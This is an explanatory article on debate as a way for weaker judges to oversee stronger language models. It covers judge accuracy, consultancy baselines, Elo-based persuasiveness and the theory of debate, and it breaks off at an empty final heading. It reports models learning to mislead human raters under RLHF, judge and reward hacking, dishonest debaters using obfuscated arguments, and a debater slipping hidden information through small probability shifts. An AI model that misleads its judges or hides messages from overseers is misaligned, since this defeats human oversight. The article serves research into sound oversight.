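# How judge accuracy in language-model debate changes as debaters become more persuasive

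## Debate, consultancy and the weaker judge

Debate is a way of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks one answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way to check systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer that may be wrong. Most of the debaters and consultants in these experiments are large language models. The main measurement is judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly.

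### Supervising a system that knows more

Supervising work is harder when checking it takes knowledge or time that the supervisor lacks. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give two examples: a solution to a graduate-level physics problem, which only a physicist can confirm, and a literature review, which takes many hours to evaluate. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. The difficulty already arises in ordinary use, where a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

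The problem matters most during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model until its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. The procedure rewards approval, which matches truth only when the raters can tell true outputs from false ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot do this, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful without necessarily making them truthful.

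Researchers disagree about how strongly this happens in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading comprehension and programming, then asked people to check the outputs under time limits of three and ten minutes. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer more often after training, by about 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

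Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of this to faults in the setup. In the reading task, the model that assigned rewards never saw the story, and the model in training saw a version too short to work out the answer from in roughly 86 to 88% of cases. They re-ran one of the three settings with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, accuracy stayed near chance, yet rewards no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The size of the original effect is therefore doubtful, but the faults do show that a rater without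 the story, a way to check quotations or an opposing argument can reward only what sounds plausible.

### One question, argued two ways

To test an oversight method, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They usually use a hidden-passage task, a reading-comprehension exercise in which the debaters can read the text and the judge cannot. Most studies draw on QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about short stories several thousand words long. The experimenters keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are fiction, the judge can seldom guess the answer from general knowledge. The debaters' only advantage in this setup is access to the text. Irving raised this point in the Quanta Magazine article *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asking, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know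 more?"

The transcripts published in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) show debates of three rounds, in which each debater may write up to 150 words per round. Debaters can reason in a private scratchpad. They can also quote the story, and a tool marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly and unverified otherwise. The judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations.

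One of these debates is about what a girl named Teena does in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbor of a boy named Eddie and goes hiking with him. In answer A, which is correct, they look for uranium, find no radioactivity and eat lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

The debaters write their opening arguments at the same time. Debater A quotes lines about searching for most of the morning and going home after sandwiches. Debater B quotes Eddie's explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive inside an atomic pile, and says he gave it on the hike. At this point the judge has relevant quotations from both sides but cannot tell the order of events. In the second round each debater replies to the other's opening. Debater A objects that Eddie gave this explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's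 mother asking him what a radioisotope is. Debater B, who has not seen this objection, gives more of the explanation. By the third round B claims only that Teena learns from Eddie throughout the story. The human judge, who has said nothing until then, cites the dinner conversation and is 85% confident in A.

Now suppose the experimenters run a consultancy on the same question and assign the consultant answer B. The consultant has read the story and can write 300 words per turn, for the same 900-word total as in the debate. It opens with Eddie's explanation, then answers two questions from the judge, one at a time, before the judge decides. Nobody in this exchange has a reason to quote Teena's mother. The judge could ask where the conversation took place, but would first have to suspect that the setting matters. Khan and colleagues remark that on this question a lone consultant could easily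 find convincing quotations for either answer.

Another of their transcripts shows a real judge in that position. The judge had to decide why nobody in a small town knows a man named Haron Gorka. He is an interstellar visitor, but the consultant was assigned to argue that he is a non-resident using a false name, and it quoted a post office clerk who had never heard of him. The judge asked the right question, whether Gorka might be using an alias because he came from another star. The consultant replied that nothing in the text showed the townspeople knew of such a visitor. When the judge pressed again, the consultant cited the clerk again, and the judge chose the false-name answer. An opponent would have quoted, in the first round, a character who says elsewhere in the story, "We've been tripping for centuries, visiting every habitable star system."

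A debate protects the judge only if the honest debater finds the decisive passage and uses it well. In a third transcript, the two sides attributed the same line of dialogue to different speakers. The debater with the correct answer kept repeating a quotation that did not identify the speaker, although the surrounding text did. The judge gave the wrong answer a 55% probability.

Debate rules vary between studies. Michael and colleagues had the judge state a probability for each answer before both debaters wrote opening statements. The judge, debater A and debater B then took turns until the judge chose to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. Arnesen and colleagues used two rounds and a judge who asked no questions.

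### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

In standard consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, either at random or by running every question twice, once for each answer. Michael and colleagues introduced this arrangement as a worst-case version of RLHF. A model that has learned to please raters may occasionally mislead them, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas a consultant assigned the wrong answer misleads the judge on purpose. The even split also makes the comparison with debate fair, since in both protocols a judge who learns nothing from the arguments is right half the time.

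When the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, judge accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *w*) / 2, where *c* is the rate at which the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is correct and *w* is the rate when it is wrong. Before any special training, the GPT-4-Turbo judge that Arnesen and colleagues used agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. If it had done so equally often for right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have been (0.72 + 0.28) / 2, or 50%. Accuracy exceeds 50% only when *c* is greater than *w*, so a consultant that always persuades the judge also leaves accuracy at 50%.

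Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because no useful assistant is wrong half the time. They add two variants closer to real use. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would give on its own. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, does the same, and its opponent argues for the other answer. These variants test whether a protocol amplifies mistakes the model already makes. High accuracy in them can be misleading because the model usually picks the right side. In this study it did so on 88% of hidden-passage questions, 84% of text questions with no passage, and 71% of questions that included images. A judge who accepted everything an open consultant argued would score exactly those percentages while providing no oversight. The informative cases are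 the remaining 12 to 29%, where the model picked the wrong answer.

Two further measurements involve no arguments. The direct-answer baseline is the judge's accuracy when it answers without the text. The other is its accuracy with the full text, which is roughly the best result one could hope for. The language-model judges of Khan and colleagues scored 48% without the text and 92.5% with it. The 48% score is evidence that the judge model had not simply memorized the stories. Human judges scored 60% without help, and the dataset's original annotators, who could read the stories, scored 89%.

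The lower point, the judge's unaided accuracy, matters because debate might beat consultancy simply because a dishonest consultant makes the judge less accurate than it would be alone. To show that debate helps, the judge has to do better with debate than it does unaided. That is much easier when the passage is hidden than on, say, a mathematics question where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Tasks of that kind have no full-text measurement.

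| Protocol | Who argues | Who chooses the side | What the judge works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nobody | Does not apply | The question and two answers |
| Full-text judge | Nobody | Does not apply | The question, two answers and the passage |
| Consultancy | One consultant | The experimenters; wrong half the time | One side's arguments |
| Open consultancy | One consultant | The consultant | One side's arguments |
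| Debate | Two debaters | The experimenters | Both sides' arguments |
| Open debate | Two debaters | One debater; the other takes what is left | Both sides' arguments |

### A verdict or a training signal

Debate has two uses. The simpler one is to reach a verdict, where two models argue over a question and a judge decides, without any training of the models. The other is to train the debaters, which was the original motivation. Bowman sketches the training loop in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The judge first practices on questions with known answers. The debaters then argue, each receives a reward equal to the judge's confidence in its answer, and the developers update the model to earn more. Nobody needs to know the correct answers after the judge has practiced, which makes the method attractive for questions that no person can answer.

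A judge that gives accurate verdicts in a test may still fail when its verdicts are used to train a model. The test uses models that have never adapted to the judge, whereas training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins approval by exploiting those mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this when a model was trained alone against a weaker judge on mathematics problems. The model's reward kept rising while its solutions got worse and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. A single round of verdicts at the start would not have revealed the decline. Their debates also have a different form, in which one copy of the model writes a solution and another criticizes it, with no assigned sides.

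In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael noted that training also aims to make the trained model more accurate, whereas work up to then had raised the accuracy of the supervisor. Most early experiments test only the judge's verdicts because this takes far fewer resources. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study describes such tests as a proxy, because in theory debate gives accurate supervision only once training has converged.

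Both kinds of experiment address whether the judge is right more often when both debaters become more persuasive. Persuasiveness here means how often a judge picks the answer a debater argues for, whether or not that answer is correct. Most studies measure accuracy in self-play, where copies of one model take the two sides, so accuracy is the share of matches won by the copy arguing for the correct answer. A better model improves both copies. The honest copy may gain more, because the evidence supports its answer and skill helps it find that evidence, but the dishonest copy may gain more if skill mostly means knowing what the judge will overlook. Self-play shows which gain is larger for a given model and judge, but not what happens when only the dishonest debater improves.

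## How persuasiveness is measured and when it helps the judge

Experimenters need an answer key to measure judge accuracy but not to measure persuasiveness. If accuracy reliably rose with persuasiveness, developers could train debaters to win on questions whose answers nobody knows and expect better verdicts. Persuasiveness and accuracy are linked by simple arithmetic, which differs between debate and consultancy.

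### Win rates and Elo ratings

A debater's win rate in a match is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues play each match twice, with the sides swapped, and average the two results. One debater is more persuasive than another if its average win rate against that opponent is above one half.

They compared 20 debaters, built from four language models, in a cross-play tournament, in which different debaters argue against one another. They strengthened some debaters with best-of-N sampling, which generates N arguments and keeps the one a scoring model rates most persuasive to the judge. Others wrote an argument and revised it after criticism from another model. The tournament covered 40 of the 190 possible pairings, chosen with the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records who have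 not yet met.

An Elo rating turns these results into one number per debater. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The fitted ratings are those whose expected win rates come closest to the observed ones. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues set it at the unassisted Claude 2.1. Kenton and colleagues (2024) divide the rating difference by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead in their study means a 61% expected win rate. Multiplying their gaps by 0.8 makes them comparable with those of Khan and colleagues.

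A debater's rating also depends on the judge. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo as judge favored the longer ones, so they imposed strict word limits. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their Gemini judges preferred arguments from other Gemini models. Human judges may rank debaters differently from model judges, since people were nearly as accurate with one weak debater as with another whose rating from model judges was 139 points higher. Ratings also reward skill at exploiting a judge's biases, so a higher rating alone doesn't show that a debater's arguments are better.

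### Why only a widening gap helps in debate

To connect ratings with accuracy, both studies treat each debater as two players, one that always argues for the correct answer and one that always argues for the wrong answer. This step does need an answer key. Let *H* be the rating of the honest debater, who has the correct answer, and *D* the rating of the dishonest one. The judge then picks the correct answer with probability

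1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *H*)/400))

In self-play, *H* − *D* is the model's correct-answer advantage, *g*, so judge accuracy is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

An advantage of 0 gives 50% judge accuracy, 100 gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 300 gives 85%. If the advantage is negative, meaning the model argues better for wrong answers, accuracy falls below 50%.

If training raises both ratings by the same number of points, the model becomes more persuasive, but *H* − *D* and the judge's accuracy stay the same. The table compares this case with two others for a hypothetical model that starts with ratings of 50 on the correct side and −50 on the wrong side.

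| What training does | New rating, correct side | New rating, wrong side | Average win rate against the old version | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | −50 | 50% | 64% |
| Helps the correct side more | 200 | 0 | 62% | 76% |
| Helps both sides equally | 150 | 50 | 63% | 64% |
| Helps the wrong side more | 100 | 100 | 64% | 50% |

All three improved versions beat the old one by about the same margin, so an experimenter with no answer key could not tell them apart, although judge accuracy ranges from 50% to 76%. Only experiments can show which row describes real models. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage grew with the overall rating on QuALITY, while Kenton and colleagues saw a less clear trend across a wider set of tasks.

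The same formula also applies when only the dishonest debater improves, a case that self-play leaves out. In the most favorable row of the table, if the improved model argues for the wrong answer against the old model, the honest side has 50 points and the dishonest side 0, so accuracy falls from the original 64% to 57%. The gain to 76% depends on the honest debater receiving the same training. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) fits separate ratings for the overseer and for the model trying to deceive it, and plots both against general ability. In its debate experiments on QuALITY, the deceiver's rating stayed roughly flat as general ability rose, while the overseer's rating increased. An advantage of plotting against general ability is that the judge's verdicts do not determine it.

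The formula assumes the same advantage on every question, but in practice the advantage varies. If half the questions have an advantage of 400 and half have none, the average is 200, but accuracy is about 70% rather than the 76% the formula gives. The formula also makes "the advantage grows with skill" and "accuracy grows with skill" nearly the same finding. Khan and colleagues measured the two on different sets of questions, so the second result confirms that the first carries over to new questions, but it is not independent evidence.

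Accuracy can also rise because a debater concedes, as models trained to be honest sometimes do when they have to argue for a wrong answer. If a debater always conceded in that position, the judge would be 100% accurate, but the debate would be useless on a question whose answer the model did not know. Khan and colleagues therefore advise improving debaters by their overall rating, which falls when a debater gives up on one side, rather than tuning them for judge accuracy.

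### The ceiling on consultancy

A consultant has no opponent, so its win rate *p* is simply how often the judge accepts what it argues. Accuracy in consultancy is (*c* + 1 − *w*)/2, the formula from the previous section, where *c* and *w* are the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong consultants. The consultant argues for each answer half the time, so *p* is (*c* + *w*)/2. That makes *w* equal to 2*p* − *c*, and substituting this gives

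accuracy = 1/2 + *c* − *p*

Because *c* cannot be more than 1, accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − *p*. This limit matters once the win rate reaches 50%, where perfect accuracy is still possible. At 72%, the rate at which the untrained judge of Arnesen and colleagues agreed with its consultant, the limit is 78%. It falls to 60% at a win rate of 90% and to 50% at a win rate of 100%.

Part of the decline in accuracy that researchers report for persuasive consultants is therefore arithmetic. Khan and colleagues built this into one of their trend lines by adding a point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy before fitting the line. That point is true by definition and did not come from an experiment.

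Accuracy can still rise with persuasiveness while it is below the ceiling. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of correct consultants and 40% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 60%. Better consultants might raise these rates to 90% and 50%. The win rate then rises from 50% to 70%, and accuracy rises to 70%, still below the limit of 80%. As in debate, accuracy falls only when wrong consultants gain more than correct ones. This is a risk because correct consultants usually start with the higher acceptance rate, so they have less room to improve. Khan and colleagues also suggest that training on human feedback has already made models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so further optimization mostly makes them better at deception.

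Debate puts no such ceiling on judge accuracy, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. In self-play, one copy's win is the other's loss, so the average win rate stays at one half however good the model becomes.

### What a fair comparison needs

A more persuasive debater therefore beats other debaters more often, while a more persuasive consultant gets the judge to accept its answer more often. Each protocol has its own win rate, so a graph of accuracy against win rate that rises for debate and falls for consultancy has a different quantity on the horizontal axis for each.

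One remedy is to plot both against optimization effort, such as the N in best-of-N sampling. Khan and colleagues also did this for consultancy, and accuracy still fell. But the ceiling remains in such a graph, because consultants with a larger N win more often.

A better remedy is to correct for the judge's tendency to agree with every consultant. Arnesen and colleagues do this with ensembled consultancy, in which the judge hears two consultants in separate conversations, one arguing for each answer, and the experimenters average the resulting probabilities. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 95% after hearing the consultant arguing for it, and gives the wrong answer 80% after hearing the other consultant. In ordinary consultancy the judge accepts both, so its accuracy on this question is 50%. The second conversation leaves 20% for the correct answer, and averaging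 that with 95% gives 57.5%, so the judge gets the question right. Averaging uses the difference in the judge's confidence, which yes-or-no verdicts discard.

Double consultancy shows the judge both sets of arguments. The consultants never see each other's arguments, so any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from rebuttal. In the experiment of Arnesen and colleagues, double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and single consultancy, which suggests that much of debate's advantage comes from showing the judge both sides. They also retrained their judge on human verdicts so that it would initially give a consultant a 50% chance of being right.

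When models choose their own answers, as in open consultancy, a judge who accepts everything looks accurate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), one model proposes a solution and, in the debate version, a critic agrees or disagrees with it. To avoid rewarding a judge who accepts everything, they report macro-F1, the average of the judge's separate scores on correct and incorrect solutions, instead of plain accuracy. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 0.41.

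They also report the false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorses. When verdicts serve as rewards, false positives matter more than false negatives, because a false positive reinforces flawed reasoning while a false negative only withholds a reward the model earned. Kenton and colleagues (2026) similarly use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts track the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. They treat a decline during training as the sign of reward hacking.

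### Measures beyond plain accuracy

**Performance gap recovered.** This measure places a protocol between the judge's accuracy alone and its accuracy with the full text:

(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the full text − accuracy alone)

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was 48% accurate alone, 75.6% after debate and 92.5% with the full text, so debate recovered 62% of the gap between judging alone and judging with the full text. Consultancy, at 54% accuracy, recovered 13%. Human judges also gained 28 points from debate, going from 60% to 88%, but their recovered share is 97% because the upper point is the original annotators' 89% accuracy. Khan and colleagues consider 89% a low estimate for the questions they selected. If the true figure were 95%, the share would drop to 80%.

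The two endpoints also vary between studies. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate training recovered 45% of a gap, or about two percentage points, but they measured the accuracy of the trained model. Their lower endpoint is a model trained against a judge without a critic, and their upper endpoint is a model trained on the answer key. Tasks without a full-text measurement always need a substitute upper endpoint of this kind.

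**Change from the judge's own starting belief.** Average accuracy doesn't show how many judges the arguments corrected and how many they misled. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask each judge for an answer and a confidence level before and after the arguments. They also arrange for about half the judges to start with a correct view of the general topic and half with a wrong one, so they can count changes of mind in both directions. Their human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates. That net gain of 16 points could mean that 16 judges in 100 were corrected and none misled, or that 36 were corrected and 20 misled. The second pattern would be a warning about more persuasive debaters, even though accuracy is the same in both cases.

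**Calibration.** A judge is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual summary is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It is 0 for a perfect judge and 0.25 for one that always gives 50%. Calibration matters most in training, where the judge's confidence is often the reward, so an overconfident judge gives a large reward for a weak argument.

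Khan and colleagues found their human judges better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, and somewhat underconfident. This calibration let them filter verdicts by confidence. Discarding human verdicts with less than 75% confidence in ordinary debates left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same transcripts, was overconfident in every protocol. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped positions, and was more than 98% confident both times. Arnesen and colleagues had the same problem with an untrained judge, which was one reason they retrained it and read its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name.

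**Agent score difference.** All the measures so far describe the judge. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose to measure the incentive of the model under supervision. They run the protocol once with a model arguing for the correct answer and once with it arguing for the wrong answer. Let *x* be the judge's probability for the correct answer in the first run, and *y* its probability for the wrong answer in the second. The agent score difference is

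log *x* − log *y*

If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The honest model gets a slightly higher reward, although the judge would accept either. The experiments use a version based on the Brier score, which simplifies to 2(*x* − *y*), or 0.4 in this example.

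This measure detects the failure that makes accuracy misleading in open consultancy. If a judge believes whatever answer a model chooses, *x* and *y* are both 1 and the difference is 0, however often the model is right. In simultaneous debate between identical copies, *y* equals 1 − *x*, and the measure reduces to the judge's log-odds for the correct answer. The correct-answer advantage *g* is also a log-odds on a different scale, equal to 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the judge is right.

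Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on the format, consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37, and a judge who heard no arguments 1.24. A consultant who could talk with the judge created a much weaker incentive for honesty than no consultant at all. Because the sample was small and debate scored only slightly higher than the unaided judge, the result is better evidence that consultancy is a weak baseline than that debate is strong.

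They also report that the difference grows with debater skill, and present this as a replication of Khan and colleagues. The evidence is weaker than it looks because of how they measure skill. Their measure, the expected agent score, averages the model's scores for arguing each answer, giving more weight to the answer that earns more. In simultaneous debate between identical copies, this measure and the agent score difference both depend only on *x*. Both increase with *x* once it is above one half, so they must rise together. Elo ratings from cross-play do not have this problem, because a debater can gain rating points without any change in its correct-answer advantage.

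## What the theory of debate predicts for stronger debaters

Experiments can measure whether a model's advantage when arguing for the correct answer grows with its skill, but they do not explain why it should. The main theoretical reason to expect this growth comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Later theorists have asked which assumptions the argument needs and what happens when those assumptions fail.

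### The 2018 game

In the original game, two agents see a question and each chooses an answer; they may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. In most later experiments, one debater has to defend the wrong answer instead of choosing its own.

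Irving and colleagues base their case for honesty on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

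Suppose Alice's opening answer is wrong. Her defense must then rely on a false claim, which a skilled Bob can identify and has a reason to expose, because her loss is his win. Alice must support the false claim with more detailed ones, at least one of which must also be false. Eventually the dispute reaches a statement simple enough for the judge to check, and Alice loses. If she can foresee this, she does better by giving the correct answer at the start. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy, both agents should therefore tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

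The judge sees only one of the many possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot tell which opening move is best but can count the score at the end. That score is much better evidence about the opening when both players are strong than when they are beginners. This is the basic reason to expect judges to reach better verdicts when the debaters are stronger.

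### What a weak judge could settle in principle

To estimate which questions debate could help a judge answer, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If a single agent proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, the class NP. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

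Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and to reach 26 she must get at least one half wrong. She might claim 15 below 50, which is correct, and 11 from 50 to 99, where there are 10. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. After six splits she could be left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge, who has only checked sums until then, finds that 91 is 7 times 13. For numbers of up to 64 binary digits, a range of about 18 quintillion numbers, the same procedure takes 64 splits.

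Bob, however, can choose the right half only if he knows how many primes each half contains. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he can work this out. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels, and it reached 59.4% accuracy with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two players then saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The players were not trained, and chose each move by searching 10,000 simulated continuations, using the classifier to predict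 the outcome.

With these players choosing the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. In these games the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, but it could try all nine and needed to succeed with only one. When the liar did not have to commit, accuracy was lower, at 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

These results show that strong play can favor the honest side, but not that accuracy rises with skill, because all the players searched equally hard. The players also could not lie about a pixel, which makes the game easier for the honest side than a debate in words. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was the rule that players could reveal only inked pixels, which kept the honest player from pointing out the blank spots where an 8 would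 have ink.

### When more skill should mean more truth

The prediction that judge accuracy rises with debater skill assumes that the debaters play close to optimally, the judge is right about the final small claim, and the honest debater can find the refutation.

Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that near-optimal agents will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument." The theory describes the end of training and does not imply steady improvement before then. A model might learn to sound convincing before it learns to find flaws. Training could also cycle if agents that have become honest lose their ability to catch lies, so that lying wins again.

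The equilibrium argument also needs opponents of similar strength. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and they rely on self-play to keep the two equal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that stronger debaters may win even from the worse position, and that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to improve its chances. The 2018 argument therefore predicts gains when both debaters improve together, but it gives no such assurance when only the dishonest one improves.

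People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate. Experiments are needed to determine whether people are above that level.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debates between people did not always meet the condition that refutations can be found. Barnes and Christiano reported on a series of debates about physics problems in *Debate update* (2020). They had found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but not for the obfuscated argument, a wrong argument whose flaw is too hard for either debater to find.

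One example of the problem uses RSA-2048, a product of two primes that is hundreds of digits long and extremely hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater answers yes, and presents a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater answers no, picks a number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. For simplicity, the example considers only the smaller factor and assumes it is equally likely to be on either side of X. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which.

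The dishonest debater can split each range again in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument consists of 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. If the debate follows a single line down to one claim and the honest debater has to guess at every split, the debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the false claim. Otherwise the judge checks a true claim, and the dishonest debater appears to be right.

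The judge cannot just distrust long arguments, because the honest debater's proof is also long and the dishonest debater can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. A judge who treats all such arguments the same way will either accept false ones or reject true ones.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They found no similar reply in their physics debates, which concerned an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In one honest argument about these problems, the debaters had written about 30 claims and were less than halfway through. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to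 be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. This evidence comes from a small group of debaters, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

A dishonest debater can easily build an argument with a hard-to-find flaw. It repeatedly chooses subclaims that sound honest, support its answer, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. More skilled debaters should be better at choosing these subclaims, which raises the dishonest debater's rating. The honest debater's rating may not keep up, because finding the flaw can take more computation than either side has. If it doesn't, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer shrinks as skill rises, and judge accuracy falls. Self-play does not prevent this, because both copies of the model are equally unable to find the flaw.

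Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check in full or if checking random parts of it would probably expose a flaw. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 50 random steps finds the false one 5% of the time. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 steps were false, the same check would expose a wrong argument more than 99% of the time. They regard this as a serious limitation, because experts are often justifiably confident in answers that they could not defend to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

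### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restricts the problem to arguments that a debater can write out in full. In the simplest version of the protocol, debater A writes down every step of a long computation or argument, B names the step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. B can work through the steps itself to find any error. The honest debater has a winning strategy that takes polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. So for these problems, a dishonest debater gains no decisive advantage by improving while its opponent does not.

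Many steps involve human judgment, which varies from person to person. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, A is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning and must decide whether to exclude one as flawed. A states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 75%. If B objects, human raters judge that one study. A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise B wins. The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this figure.

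The guarantee has three main assumptions. A person with enough time could have checked the whole argument, the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and small errors in those judgments have only a limited effect on the final answer. The last assumption, called the *K*-Lipschitz condition, is that if the probability of each judgment shifts by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points.

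The number of human judgments needed grows with *K* squared but does not depend on the length of the argument. At *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge reject A's stated probability if it is off by 1/600 or more, and prescribes about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment to detect an error of that size. The theorem therefore shows that the number of judgments need not grow with the task, but not that a developer could afford to run the protocol as written.

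A debater can also use this tolerance for small errors to convey information unrelated to the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that a debater can do this by slightly shifting its stated probabilities while keeping an acceptable chance of winning. The total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Judge accuracy would not reveal this, because the verdict can still be correct.

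Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when no argument of manageable length exists. A later post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), explains that natural ways of extending the protocol to such cases, in which debaters break a claim into smaller ones, are again vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

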